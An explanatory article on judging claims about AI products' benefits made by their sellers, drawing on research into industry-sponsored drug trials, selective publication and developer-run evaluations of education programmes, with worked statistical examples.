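# How to Weigh Claims of AI's Benefits Made by Those Who Profit from Them

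## What counts as a commercial stake, and what does it take to show a benefit?

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) products to schools, hospitals and employers also produce much of the research on whether those products help. Readers must decide how far to discount that research, which means lowering a reported benefit, or their confidence in it, because of who produced it and how. Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades, mostly in drug trials, and education researchers have measured it for teaching programmes.

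Suppose, as a typical case, that a company selling an AI reading tutor makes an offer to a school district with 4,000 primary pupils and attaches its own study. Real companies make such offers. SchoolAI, which sells an AI platform for classrooms, has advertised research showing a "28% critical thinking gain", but further down, the same press release reports significant gains for teachers who built six or more exercises on the platform and none for those who hardly used it. Public bodies are already buying. According to the trade outlet K-12 Dive, Indiana supported AI tutoring in 112 schools in 2023-24, and Maryland took out 4,350 student licences for Khanmigo, an AI tutor. Few buyers seem to ask for much proof. UNESCO's *Global Education Monitoring Report Summary* (2023) cites a survey in 17 US states in which only 11% of teachers and administrators had requested peer-reviewed evidence before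 adopting a product.

### How a company's interest enters a study

A commercial stake is a financial interest in a study's result, held by its funder, its authors or their employer. It is narrower than a conflict of interest, which the US Institute of Medicine defined in 2009 as circumstances that create a risk of a secondary interest unduly influencing professional judgement (wording from Hróbjartsson, *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)*). The definition refers only to a risk, so an honest researcher can have a stake, and having one proves nothing about the work.

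A company is most directly involved in a study when it runs the study itself. In Digital Health News' *Experts caution against 'snake oil' claims in AI research* (2026), Joe Zhang, head of data science at the London AI Centre, described the hospital version, in which the team that built a tool also evaluates it, sometimes only on the data used to build it. A company can also fund a study that others carry out, or supply something the researchers need instead of money. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance on writing trial protocols, lists free drugs, equipment, statistical analysis and medical writers as examples of this indirect support. For AI products, the equivalents are free licences and, probably more important, the usage records that only the company holds.

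A company can also employ or pay an author. Professors from Northwestern, Carnegie Mellon and the Wharton School work part-time at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as "Economists in Residence". OpenAI also supports projects by outside academics who keep their university posts. A reader who sees only the university's name on a paper may miss either kind of relationship.

A company may also control publication, which is the hardest thing to see from outside because a published paper doesn't show what went unpublished. Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021), in *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, used freedom-of-information requests to get the protocols of 42 Danish-approved medical trials with industry involvement. A company was the main or only sponsor of 32 trials. Of those 32, 29 had documents restricting the researchers' right to publish, and 23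 let the company stop the trial early for any reason. In the other ten trials, a non-commercial body was in charge and a company gave only drugs, devices, staff or part of the money. Only one of the ten had publication restrictions. The sample is small and the approvals date from 2012 and 2013, but the difference is large enough to suggest that "supported by industry" covers two quite different arrangements. The restrictions also varied in strength. Some companies could only read a draft and comment, while in half of all 42 trials they could delay publication.

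The evidence for the closest AI example is weaker. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* excerpts a December 2025 WIRED report in which four unnamed people alleged that OpenAI had grown hesitant to publish research on AI's negative economic effects. OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope. Outsiders cannot tell who is right because the evidence would be unpublished papers.

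Disclosure gives buyers some help in judging a sponsored claim. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the reporting standard for randomised trials, requires authors to state who funded a trial and what part the funder played in its design, conduct, analysis and reporting. In one of its sample statements, the funders had no role in any of these. In another, the drug company Merck Sharp and Dohme had a role in everything from the design to the writing. A statement like that about an AI product would tell a buyer far more than the sponsor's name alone.

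How common are these stakes? Writers on the subject often assume that most studies of AI products come from vendors. UNESCO's version, "A lot of the evidence comes from those trying to sell it", is more modest and easier to defend. The stronger version needs checking field by field. Hróbjartsson puts industry funding at 69% of drug trials but 40% of trials in general. For AI in radiology, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, checked the authors, funding and disclosures of 421 papers on products certified for sale in Europe, and classed 188 of them (44.7%) as independent of the vendor. So the premise holds there, just. For education there is no comparable count. Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026) at Stanford reviewed 52 papers on generative AI in education, chosen for strong evidence of cause and effect, and only a few name a product's maker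 as author, among them two by Google's LearnLM team. But the review's tables give each paper's design, sample and findings and leave out its funder. (Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, is one of the review's own funders.)

### Four kinds of claim

Knowing who paid does not tell the district what the study is supposed to show. "It works" can mean at least four things:

- The system scores well on a test. To show this, someone runs it on questions or scans it has not met before, ideally from places that took no part in building it.
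- Users like it or save time. Surveys and time records can show this, if there is a comparison with people working the old way.
- People's outcomes improve: pupils read better, patients live longer. This takes a comparison group, and a measurement of the people rather than of the software.
- The economy or society gains. This takes all of the above plus the costs, including costs that land on somebody else.

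Radiologists have a more detailed version of the list. Antonissen and colleagues sort papers on a six-level scale that runs from technical feasibility and accuracy, through changes in the radiologist's diagnosis and in treatment, to patients' health and society's costs. Only about 24% of the papers went beyond feasibility and accuracy. For software that looks for lung nodules, evidence becomes scarce at a lower level of the scale. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* (Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2026) found 60 studies of 16 products. Of those studies, 42 measured accuracy and none measured what happened to patients.

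Readers can easily mistake a true claim about a test for a claim about people. Suppose the maker of the reading tutor gives its software 1,000 questions from the state's fourth-grade reading exam, and the software gets 950 right. The company's brochure then advertises "95% mastery of fourth-grade reading standards". Nobody has tested any pupils, but a school board member will very likely take this accurate claim to mean that pupils who use the tutor reach 95%, or at least do much better than before.

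*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested three large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, on ten written medical scenarios. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Then 1,298 members of the British public worked through the same scenarios, some with one of the models and others with whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search. People with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and people without one did better. Users left out symptoms, models misread questions, and even when a model had suggested the right condition, users often did not put it in their answer. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are well behind today's, and newer ones may be better at getting people to describe their symptoms. But a higher exam score would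 not show that, because in this experiment the models' scores on licensing-exam questions were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them.

Satisfaction is just as poor a stand-in for outcomes. In one English trial that Walker and colleagues summarise, 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 studied texts with a chatbot, by taking notes, or with both. They preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful, but the pupils who had only the chatbot learned least. Saving time is a real benefit if that is what the buyer wants. In another English trial on their list, science teachers with ChatGPT spent 25 fewer minutes a week preparing lessons, a cut of 31%, with no detected loss of quality. That supports a claim about teachers' workload but does not yet show a benefit to pupils.

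Monash Lens' *AI is everywhere in health education. The hype is outrunning the evidence* states, "The claim and the evidence should match", and adds that a teacher who drafts a practice quiz with AI does not need a randomised trial first. By the same rule, a district that buys an AI tutor to raise reading scores needs evidence of its effect on reading scores.

### Reading the numbers

The district's imaginary tutor can illustrate the main statistical terms. Suppose the state reading test has an average score of 500 points and a standard deviation (SD) of 80. The SD measures how widely individual pupils' scores spread around the average.

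In a randomised controlled trial, researchers pick 200 of 400 pupils at random to get the tutor. At the end of the year, the tutor group scores 512 on average and the other group 500. Because the groups were chosen at random, keen pupils and good teachers should be about equally common in both, so the 12-point difference is a fair estimate of the tutor's effect.

A quasi-experiment compares users with similar non-users without randomly assigning anyone to either group. If pupils whose teachers chose the tutor gained 12 points over the year and similar pupils elsewhere gained 5, the tutor seems to add 7 points. But if the teachers who volunteered were better to begin with, and their classes would have gained 9 points anyway, the tutor added only 3. Researchers try to match the groups on earlier scores and family income, which helps, but they can only match on what they have measured. SchoolAI's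 comparison of heavy and light users is open to the same objection, because teachers who build many exercises may differ from teachers who build none in ways unrelated to the software.

Effect size puts results from different tests on one scale. It is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation, so a difference of 12 points with a standard deviation of 80 is 12 / 80 = 0.15 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, that moves a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 56th percentile. Walker and colleagues list a real result of this size, from a trial with 770 Taiwanese high-school students in which an AI tutor chose the order of practice problems. They also list a larger result, 0.258 SD, from Google's own trial of its Gemini tutor in Sierra Leone.

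A confidence interval shows how far chance alone could have moved the result. With 200 pupils in each group, the 95% interval around 12 points runs from about −4 to 28, so the trial is compatible with a large gain or none. With 2,000 in each group, it narrows to roughly 7 to 17. In the medical-advice experiment, people without a model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, with an interval of 1.45 to 2.13. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, so chance is a poor explanation. The interval accounts only for chance, so it would look the same if a company had run five tests and reported only the most flattering one.

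The intention-to-treat effect is the average over everyone assigned to the product, whether they used it or not. Suppose the 12 points are such an average, and only 100 of the 200 pupils opened the tutor. If it did nothing for the other 100, those who used it gained 24 points on average, which is the treatment-on-the-treated effect. Sellers will naturally prefer to quote the larger figure, but a district that pays for all its pupils gets an average gain of 12 points per pupil.

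Low use is a plausible assumption. The news report *Study: Giving Kids Access to AI Tutors Doesn’t Mean They’ll Use Them* describes two randomised trials of an AI reading tutor, run by Stanford researchers with about 350 children who were expected to do at least two 30-minute sessions a week. K-12 Dive's *AI tutor access alone doesn’t equate to student gains, study says* reports that they averaged 2.18 minutes a week in one district and 5.23 in the other. Robinson, one of the researchers, says in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) that this does not show that AI tutoring fails: "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out." The trials give a district a fair idea of what it gets by handing out licences, but almost no idea of what an hour a week with the tutor would do.

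A meta-analysis combines many studies into one estimate and usually gives more weight to the more precise ones. If a study with 2,000 pupils finds 0.05 SD and one with 200 finds 0.40, the plain average is 0.225, but weighting by size gives 0.08. A single study can change the estimate substantially. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which covers programming, reports a pooled effect on learning that ranges from 0.06 to 0.21 depending on which study is left out.

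Publication bias arises when favourable results get published more often than unfavourable ones. If ten small studies test a tutor whose true effect is 0.05 SD, their estimates might scatter by chance from −0.25 to 0.30 and average 0.05. If only the four highest are published, at 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10, a reader who averages them gets 0.21, even though nobody has falsified anything. Statisticians check for this bias mainly by looking for small studies with suspiciously large effects, and the programming meta-analysis found no sign of it. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a regularly updated meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics learning, allows for publication bias in its model and estimates an effect of 0.50 SD, with a range from 0.00 to 0.72. Such checks are weak when there are few studies, and they do not reveal who funded them. *Reporting of financial conflicts of interest in meta-analyses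 of drug trials* found that fewer than half of the meta-analyses it examined reported who had funded the trials they pooled. Readers can therefore miss a commercial stake when they rely on a meta-analysis, which is supposed to give the most reliable answer.

### Lowering the estimate or lowering confidence

The district now has a company study of 4,000 pupils with a gain of 12 points and an interval of 7 to 17, and it knows the company has a stake. People who say they would "take the result with a pinch of salt" may mean either of two things, which lead to different decisions.

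There are two ways to discount the tutor's reported 12-point gain. One is to lower the estimate, on the grounds that the true gain is probably nearer 8 points. The other is to keep 12 as the best guess but be less confident in it, with a plausible range of about −4 to 28. Suppose the tutor is worth its price only if it adds at least 10 points. A district that has lowered its estimate to 8 should not buy it. If the district has only lowered its confidence, its best guess is still above 10, but it has a real chance of wasting its money, which is a good reason to try the tutor in a few schools before paying for all of them.

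The two moves need different grounds. Lowering the estimate requires some reason to think that studies of this sort run high, and by roughly how much. Evidence of direction exists: a review cited in *SPIRIT 2025* found favourable conclusions about a third more often in industry-funded studies than in others. But that is a count of conclusions, and it does not tell the district how many points to take off. Lowering confidence requires only ignorance that matters, for instance about who held the data or whether the company ran three other studies and shelved them. The company can repair that kind of doubt by opening its records. (In practice the two are not sealed off from each other, because a reader who trusts a study less will lean more on what similar products have achieved, and that usually pulls the best guess down as well.)

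*Development of a Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)* (Lundh, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) describes a new tool for people who review medical trials. Reviewers judge whether a trial's funding and conflicts of interest give cause for notable concern, and separately whether there was enough information to tell. The tool doesn't discount trials that raise concern by a standard amount, but reviewers can run the pooled analysis with and without them to see whether the result changes.

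## What did medicine learn from drug trials paid for by manufacturers?

Eight years before the TACIT tool appeared, its first author, Andreas Lundh, led a review that shows why such a tool would be useful. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, was published by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. It combines the results of earlier papers that each split a set of drug or device studies by who had paid for them and counted how often each group favoured the product. One such paper might cover statins and another nicotine patches. The reviewers found 75 of these papers, which together compare more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

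Sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 independent trials favour a product, about 63 of every 100 sponsored trials do. Sponsored studies also drew favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). On harms, the reviewers had only four papers, and the interval of 0.64 to 2.93 was too wide to support a conclusion. They graded the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Another 19 papers examined the size of the effects, but in such different ways that the reviewers could not combine them.

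Cochrane's reviewers checked whether companies run sloppier trials and found no difference between sponsored studies and others in how researchers randomised patients, hid the next assignment from the staff enrolling them, followed patients up or selected outcomes to report. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which drug. The reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias that standard risk-of-bias assessments cannot explain.

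A sponsored study can do well on a standard checklist of methods and still mislead. Suppose a company tests its own pill against a rival's and gives the rival's pill at twice the sensible dose, so that patients on it have more side effects. A computer assigns patients at random, nobody knows who is taking which pill, nobody drops out, and the company reports every outcome it promised. *The Cochrane risk of bias assessment tool 2 (RoB 2)* lists the five headings of the current checklist: randomisation, deviations from the intended treatment, missing data, measurement of the outcome, and selection of the reported result. This trial does well under all five, because patients on the rival's pill really did fare worse. No heading covers whether the dose was fair, or whether the company ran two more trials and left them unpublished.

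According to Medical Xpress (2017), the key concern for Lisa Bero, one of the Cochrane reviewers, was that no standard tool counted sponsorship as a risk of bias. Some reviewers have since added their own item on sponsorship. *Immunomodulators and immunosuppressants for progressive multiple sclerosis*, also a Cochrane review, rated an industry-funded trial at high risk of bias if the funder had handled the data, helped to write the report or approved the final text.

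The Cochrane reviewers also write that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. Papers of this kind typically compare sponsored and unsponsored trials across a whole class of drugs or field of medicine. In such a comparison, a company that paid for trials of only its most promising drugs would get favourable results more often even if the trials were unbiased. Distinguishing bias from this selection requires comparing sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same drugs.

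### Rival drugs that each beat the other

In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006), Heres, Davis and colleagues collected 42 reports of trials that compared two of the newer antipsychotics, drugs for schizophrenia, directly with each other. Drug companies had sponsored 33 of them. The researchers took the abstracts, or summaries, of 30 sponsored trials, replaced the drug names with "Drug A" and "Drug B" and masked the doses. Two doctors who did not know the sponsors then rated which drug each abstract favoured. They agreed every time, and in 27 of the 30 abstracts the favoured drug was the sponsor's.

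Trials comparing Eli Lilly's olanzapine with Janssen's risperidone tended to reach opposite conclusions, depending on which company had paid. Companies' habit of backing good drugs cannot explain this pattern, since the two drugs cannot each be better than the other. If olanzapine were simply the better drug, it should have won in Janssen's trials as well as Lilly's.

Two of the authors then read the full reports, this time knowing the sponsors, and looked for choices that could have biased the results. None of the choices they describe involved false numbers.

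A company can choose a question whose answer it expects to favor its drug. Heres and colleagues give the example of a weight-gain trial that compares a drug already known to add little weight with one known to add a lot. The result will be true, but hardly anyone doubted it beforehand. The economist Tamar Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, describes a trial that Merck ran on its painkiller Vioxx after the drug was approved. The stated purpose was to show that Vioxx caused fewer stomach problems than naproxen. Merck's chief scientist counted the trial among "small marketing studies which are intellectually redundant".

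Manufacturers can also favor their own drug through the dose they choose for a rival's. By the mid-1990s, several studies had found that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses caused more movement side effects with no extra benefit. Some later trials by competitors allowed up to 12 mg, while trials by Janssen, which makes risperidone, used 2 to 6 mg. Competitors often capped olanzapine at 15 mg a day, below its most effective dose of 20 mg. Doctors also have to raise the dose of risperidone in steps, which olanzapine doesn't require, so patients in a trial of a few weeks spend less time on a full dose of risperidone.

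The choice of patients can also affect a trial's result. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when several newer rivals were tested against it, so some of the available patients had already taken it without success. Enrolling those patients puts risperidone at a disadvantage, and readers could seldom tell from the reports whether a trial had done so. Oostrom describes a similar problem with trials of St John's wort, a herbal remedy. A 1996 meta-analysis without company sponsorship found that it worked better than a placebo, a dummy pill, in mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then ran a trial and found the herb ineffective in major depression. Critics replied that Pfizer's patients were seriously depressed, and that even the herb's strongest advocates didn't claim it helped such patients. Pfizer's side had criticisms of the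 older studies too, including that they had compared the herb with antidepressants at inadequate doses, and both objections may well be right.

A trial's sponsor also chooses which outcome to measure. A surrogate outcome is a measurement that stands in for what patients care about, as cholesterol stands in for heart attacks. Using one makes a trial shorter and smaller, but a drug can improve the surrogate without helping anyone. Psychiatric trials have a milder version of this problem, because nearly all of them measure success on a rating scale that a clinician fills in. The trials in Oostrom's data lasted nine weeks on average, so even if they were all honest, they would show little about whether patients were back at work a year later. An AI tutor's maker faces the same temptation to choose a convenient measure, such as scores on exercises inside its own software.

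Some of the antipsychotic trials aimed to show only that the sponsor's drug was no worse than its rival. Researchers running such a trial must decide how much worse a drug can be and still count as "no worse". In two trials that Heres and colleagues reviewed, a drug with just over 60% of the rival's effect could pass. Heres and colleagues also object to a design in which patients who do not respond in the first eight weeks leave the study, and the researchers then report further improvement among those who remain.

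Heres and colleagues call most of the choices subtle and see no attempt to mislead in them. They also admit that nothing proves any particular choice changed a result. Only repeating the trial with a fairer dose could show that. One of their suggestions is to ask the rival company, before the trial starts, what dose of its drug to use.

### What the regulator saw and what doctors could read

A company makes its remaining choices after the data are in. Outsiders can rarely check these choices because they see only what is published. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) got around this by using records from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the FDA every trial it plans to use to support its application, and must state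 the outcome and analysis in advance. After the trial, it gives the FDA the raw data, and the agency's statisticians repeat the analysis. Turner and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched for the matching journal articles. When they couldn't find an article for a trial, they wrote to the company.

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Article agrees with the FDA | Article presents the trial as positive, against the FDA's verdict | No article found | Total |
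|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 3 | 11 | 22 | 36 |

A doctor who read every journal article would have seen 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) positive. The FDA saw 74 trials and judged 38 of them (51%) positive. The average effect was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data. The journals therefore overstated the benefit by about a third, and a reader would have had to subtract about a quarter of the published effect to get the FDA's figure. The overstatement ranged from 11% to 69% across the 12 drugs.

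In all 11 trials in the middle column, the drug had failed on the outcome that the company named in advance. The articles led with a different, favorable result. Two reported the failed outcome further down, and nine left it out. Cochrane's reviewers probably saw no difference in selective outcome reporting because reviewers who have only the published article often cannot tell that an outcome has changed. Few of the articles that Turner and colleagues read even identified the main outcome.

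Researchers can also change the analysis. Regulators require intention-to-treat results, but according to *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*, published antidepressant reports mainly used analyses that left out dropouts, some of whom had stopped because the drug was not working or made them ill. The article also describes how companies recorded suicidal thoughts and attempts under headings such as "emotional lability" or "treatment failure", which hid them from view.

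The FDA's figures and the journals' figures describe the same trials, so the whole gap between them arose between the end of the trials and publication. The quality of the drugs, the dose and the choice of patients cannot explain it. But companies had filed all 74 trials to get drugs approved, so there was no independent group to compare them with. Academic researchers may also leave disappointing results unpublished, and this study could not have detected it.

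Turner and colleagues also could not tell whether the companies had withheld papers or the journals had rejected them. The editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published the study, said that a third of the trials in the journal in 2003 had negative results, according to KFF Health News' *Pharmaceutical Companies Often Do Not Publish Negative Results From Clinical Trials*. That shows at least one leading journal was open to them. Differences between drugs are also weak evidence that the companies were responsible. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* gives the share of trials missing from the journals as zero for fluoxetine and 67% for bupropion, and a general editorial bias against negative results should have affected both. But there were only about six trials per drug, and some drugs had fewer negative trials to withhold.

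The drugs did have a benefit, though the journals had exaggerated it. Psychiatric News notes that each of the 12 still beat placebo when Turner and colleagues combined all the trials, published or not.

In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the earlier analysis with 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA again judged about half the trials positive, and this time all of those were published in journals. Of the 15 others, seven (47%) were published as not positive, compared with 11% for the older drugs on a slightly revised count. The journals' exaggeration of the drugs' effect fell from 0.10 SD to 0.05 SD. It was close to zero for the two newest drugs, and there was no overall gap when only doses that the FDA had clearly approved were counted.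 The number of trials is small, and several things changed at once, including the rules on registering trials.

Some manufacturers still reported their trials selectively. Vilazodone had two positive trials and five failed ones. Only the positive trials appeared in journals, so the drug's effect looked like 0.28 SD in print, compared with 0.16 SD in the FDA's data. Two trials of desvenlafaxine had each failed on the agreed outcome. The published article combined them and used a different method to fill in results for patients who had dropped out, and the combined result was statistically significant. The article reported the two separate failures only from the fifth page of its results onwards. When Turner and colleagues pooled the same two trials by the original method, the effect was 0.10 SD, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.28.

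### Spin

Spin is wording that presents a result more favourably than the data justify. It can occur without hidden trials or altered analyses, and readers can detect it by comparing a paper's conclusions with its results. Cochrane's reviewers combined six papers and found that conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies than in independent ones, with a ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98). At that ratio, if conclusions matched results in 90 of every 100 independent studies, they would match in about 75 of every 100 sponsored ones.

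Heres and colleagues describe an abstract that reported the advantage of the sponsor's drug in detail, as a statistically significant difference, but mentioned side effects that counted against the drug without saying whether those differences were significant. They also found companies presenting one trial on several conference posters, each with a different first author, so a hurried visitor could mistake them for independent studies.

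Part of Heres and colleagues' headline figure probably reflects spin, because they rated abstracts rather than data, on a scale with no midpoint. An abstract that called two drugs about equal but dwelt on the minor advantages of one counted as a win for that drug. The Carlat Psychiatry Report's *Small Efficacy Differences Between Atypicals in Treating Schizophrenia* (2009) summarises a later meta-analysis that combined symptom scores from 76 trials with 13,558 participants. Olanzapine did better than risperidone and quetiapine, and risperidone did better than quetiapine, so the circle in the title of Heres and colleagues' paper disappears. The results could still favour whichever company ran the most trials, but they contradict each other less than the abstracts did.

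Meta-analyses are open to spin as well. *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support* found that 40% of the industry-supported ones recommended the new drug without reservation, compared with 22% of the others. The sample was small enough that chance could explain the difference, but the same researchers had earlier found a clear difference between meta-analyses matched by drug and disease.

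### Do companies just test better drugs?

Companies have a reasonable reply to most of this. Trials are expensive, so a sensible company tests drugs that already look likely to work, and it would then get favourable results more often than a university that tests whatever is scientifically interesting. Company trials also tend to be well run. Heres and colleagues credit them with central randomisation, regular audits and staff who know the drug thoroughly. The nine trials in their collection without company funding had between 9 and 113 patients per group, and small trials easily miss real differences. Trials also need funding, and *Cochrane in CORR®: Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Devji and Busse, 2017) puts the number that industry funds at six times the number funded by the US federal government.

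Oostrom found the best way so far to test this reply. Companies and outsiders often run trials of the same pair of drugs, so one can see whether the results change with the funder. In the 1990s and 2000s, the drug company Wyeth paid for 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor came out ahead in 12. In three trials of the same two drugs with other funding, Effexor came out ahead once.

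Oostrom used 509 published, randomised, double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics to compare how the same drugs performed with and without their makers' involvement. In trials involving the maker of paroxetine, for example, 47% of patients on the drug responded, against 31% on placebo, a gap of 16 percentage points. In trials without the maker, the figures were 25% and 23%, a gap of 2 points. The difference between the gaps is a sponsorship effect of 14 points for the same drug against placebo. Placebo patients also did better in the sponsored trials, so the two sets of trials must have differed in something besides the funder. Comparing the gaps removes the effect of anything that raised both groups equally, but doesn't correct for other differences. The sponsorship effect was positive in 31 of 42 such combinations of drugs.

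On average, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker was involved. Oostrom measures this as 0.17 standard deviations (SD), on top of a typical difference of 0.35 SD. These are standard deviations of results across groups of patients in different trials, not of individual patients' scores, so the 0.17 can't be compared with the 0.10 SD that Turner and colleagues found. The percentage is safer to remember, but it depends on which trials are compared. The effect was 39% when at least one trial in a pair had no company behind it. It was 83% when every trial had industry money and only the company changed, as one would expect if the funding favors one drug in some trials and its rival in others. The 39% figure is the closer match for someone choosing between a seller's study and an independent one.

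Oostrom found that the companies' reply is partly true, since they do fund trials of more effective drugs than governments and universities do. They also choose weaker drugs to compare them with. Simple comparisons of sponsored and independent trials, including the main figures in the Cochrane review, can't separate the effects of these choices from bias. But neither choice can explain the 49%, because it comes from trials that tested the same drugs against the same alternatives.

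Timing could still explain part of the effect. A drug might win approval after a lucky run of early trials, mostly paid for by its maker, and later trials by other people might then lower the average result. The maker's trials would look biased even if they weren't. When Oostrom used only trials from after approval, the effect shrank by 15%, so this kind of luck may explain a little of it.

The rest seems to come mostly from trials that were never published. A drug's result affected whether a trial was published far more when the drug's maker was involved. Oostrom had data on 77 unpublished trials, and adding them reduced the sponsorship effect by 20%. But many more must be missing, because Oostrom had results for only 23% of the 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. If each known unpublished trial represents four, the effect falls by about half. If all the trials in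 the data, published and unpublished, are only a quarter of those actually run, it falls by about 90%. Oostrom describes these as rough calculations that need strong assumptions.

Heres and colleagues suspected the choice of doses and patients, but Oostrom, who could measure dose, length, age, sex, severity and dropout, estimated that such design choices explain just 4% of the sponsorship effect. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The interval around that 4% runs from −38% to 45%, so design could still matter a good deal. Most of Oostrom's trials tested antidepressants, often against placebo, which leaves no rival drug to give at an unfavourable dose. The antipsychotic trials were too few to show a clear sponsorship effect on their own. The data also didn't record some design choices, such as how closely staff watched over patients. For antidepressants, at least, two quite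 different methods now suggest that the main problem is what happens after a trial ends.

Drug makers' studies do not always favour the drug. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found larger benefits in animal experiments without industry funding, even among studies with comparable safeguards such as blinding. One plausible reason is that a company's incentives change as a drug moves from development to sale. A company deciding whether to pay for human trials loses money if its animal experiments overstate the drug's benefits, while an academic lab may need a striking result to get published. Once the drug is on sale, the company still has reason to want accurate results, but it also wants results that help sell the drug.

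## Do developers' studies of educational products report larger effects?

Oostrom's method of comparing trials of the same drug has a close counterpart in education. In *Average Effect Sizes in Developer-Commissioned and Independent Evaluations*, Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020) compared developers' studies of teaching programmes with independent studies. They took both from the What Works Clearinghouse, an archive that the US Department of Education launched in 2002 to help schools choose products. The clearinghouse's reviewers check each study against design standards.

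*Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, the team's own summary, reports that developers' studies found average effects 1.7 times as large as independent studies of the same programme did. The team calls this gap the developer effect. At that ratio, a programme that adds 0.10 SD in an independent study would add 0.17 SD in its developer's study, so a reader would have to reduce the developer's figure by about 41% to reach the independent one.

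The Hechinger Report, a US education news outlet, reported that a 2019 draft of the work covered 96 independent studies and 73 by developers. All were of reading or maths programmes, and the oldest dated from 1984. Wolf counted a study as a developer's if the programme's inventor or distributor, or an employee of either, took part in the research, or if the developer had commissioned it from outside researchers.

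Not all developers have a commercial stake. A professor who invents a free maths course and then evaluates it is a developer too, with a reputation at risk but perhaps no money. Wolf's explanation is as much about belief as profit: "Developers are proud of their products. They believe in them." The studies were also hard to sort, because they didn't always disclose a developer's funding and Wolf often had to ask the researchers. If any developer-funded studies still ended up in the independent group, the true gap is probably larger than 1.7.

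### Do developers just have better programmes?

Developers' studies still showed larger effects after Wolf took into account the type of program, the children's ages and the size of the study. One-to-one tutoring usually produces larger gains than a curriculum for a whole class, younger children gain more than older ones, and small studies report larger effects than big ones. So if developers had mostly run small studies of tutoring for six-year-olds, their average would be high without any bias.

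Drug companies' main defence is that they test better products, and developers could say the same. As with Oostrom's drugs, the gap persisted when Wolf compared studies of the same programmes. In the 18 programmes in the draft that had both developers' and independent studies, developers' studies showed gains 80% larger, compared with 70% larger across the whole collection. The published paper also concludes that better programmes do not explain the gap.

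Eighteen programmes is a small sample, though, and the same programme can run differently in two places. A developer may choose keen schools for its study and send staff to help the teachers. The pupils' extra gain would then be real, but a district that bought only the licences wouldn't get it.

Wolf and colleagues say the cause is unclear, but they found some evidence that developers withhold disappointing results. A government or foundation that pays for a study expects a report whatever the result, while a developer can choose not to release a study or can leave out the tests that showed no gain. Wolf suspects that developers "brand a failed trial a 'pilot' and file it away". Withholding results would fit the evidence on antidepressants, where unpublished trials seemed to account for much of the sponsorship effect.

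Some developers also changed which pupils they counted. In one of their studies, researchers dropped pupils from the group using the programme after they had been randomly assigned to it. At the conference where Wolf presented the draft, the reading specialist Timothy Shanahan described a reading study that left out struggling pupils who had not finished the programme. The comparison group kept its struggling readers, so the programme looked better than it was. An intention-to-treat analysis would have included all the pupils assigned to each group.

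### Tests written around the product

Developers often write their own tests too, and the choice of test can change a result more than any of this. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two classes gets the AI reading tutor for a term. The tutor teaches 40 words, such as "evaporate" and "reluctant", while the other class has its usual lessons. The company then gives both classes a 20-question vocabulary test, and every question uses one of the 40 words. The other class already knows about half of them and averages 10 marks, while the tutor class averages 14. If the standard deviation is 4 marks, the effect is (14 − 10) / 4 = 1.0 SD, which would be very large for a school programme.

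Both classes also take a general reading test with 50 questions and a standard deviation of 8 marks. Only two questions depend on words from the tutor's list. The tutor raises a pupil's chance of getting each of these right from 50% to 70%, which adds 0.2 marks per question, or 0.4 in total. The effect is 0.4 / 8 = 0.05 SD. (In a real trial with two classes, random variation would hide a difference that small.) The company can truthfully advertise the effect of 1.0 SD, but the other class was also learning, perhaps 40 words of its own, and nobody tested those.

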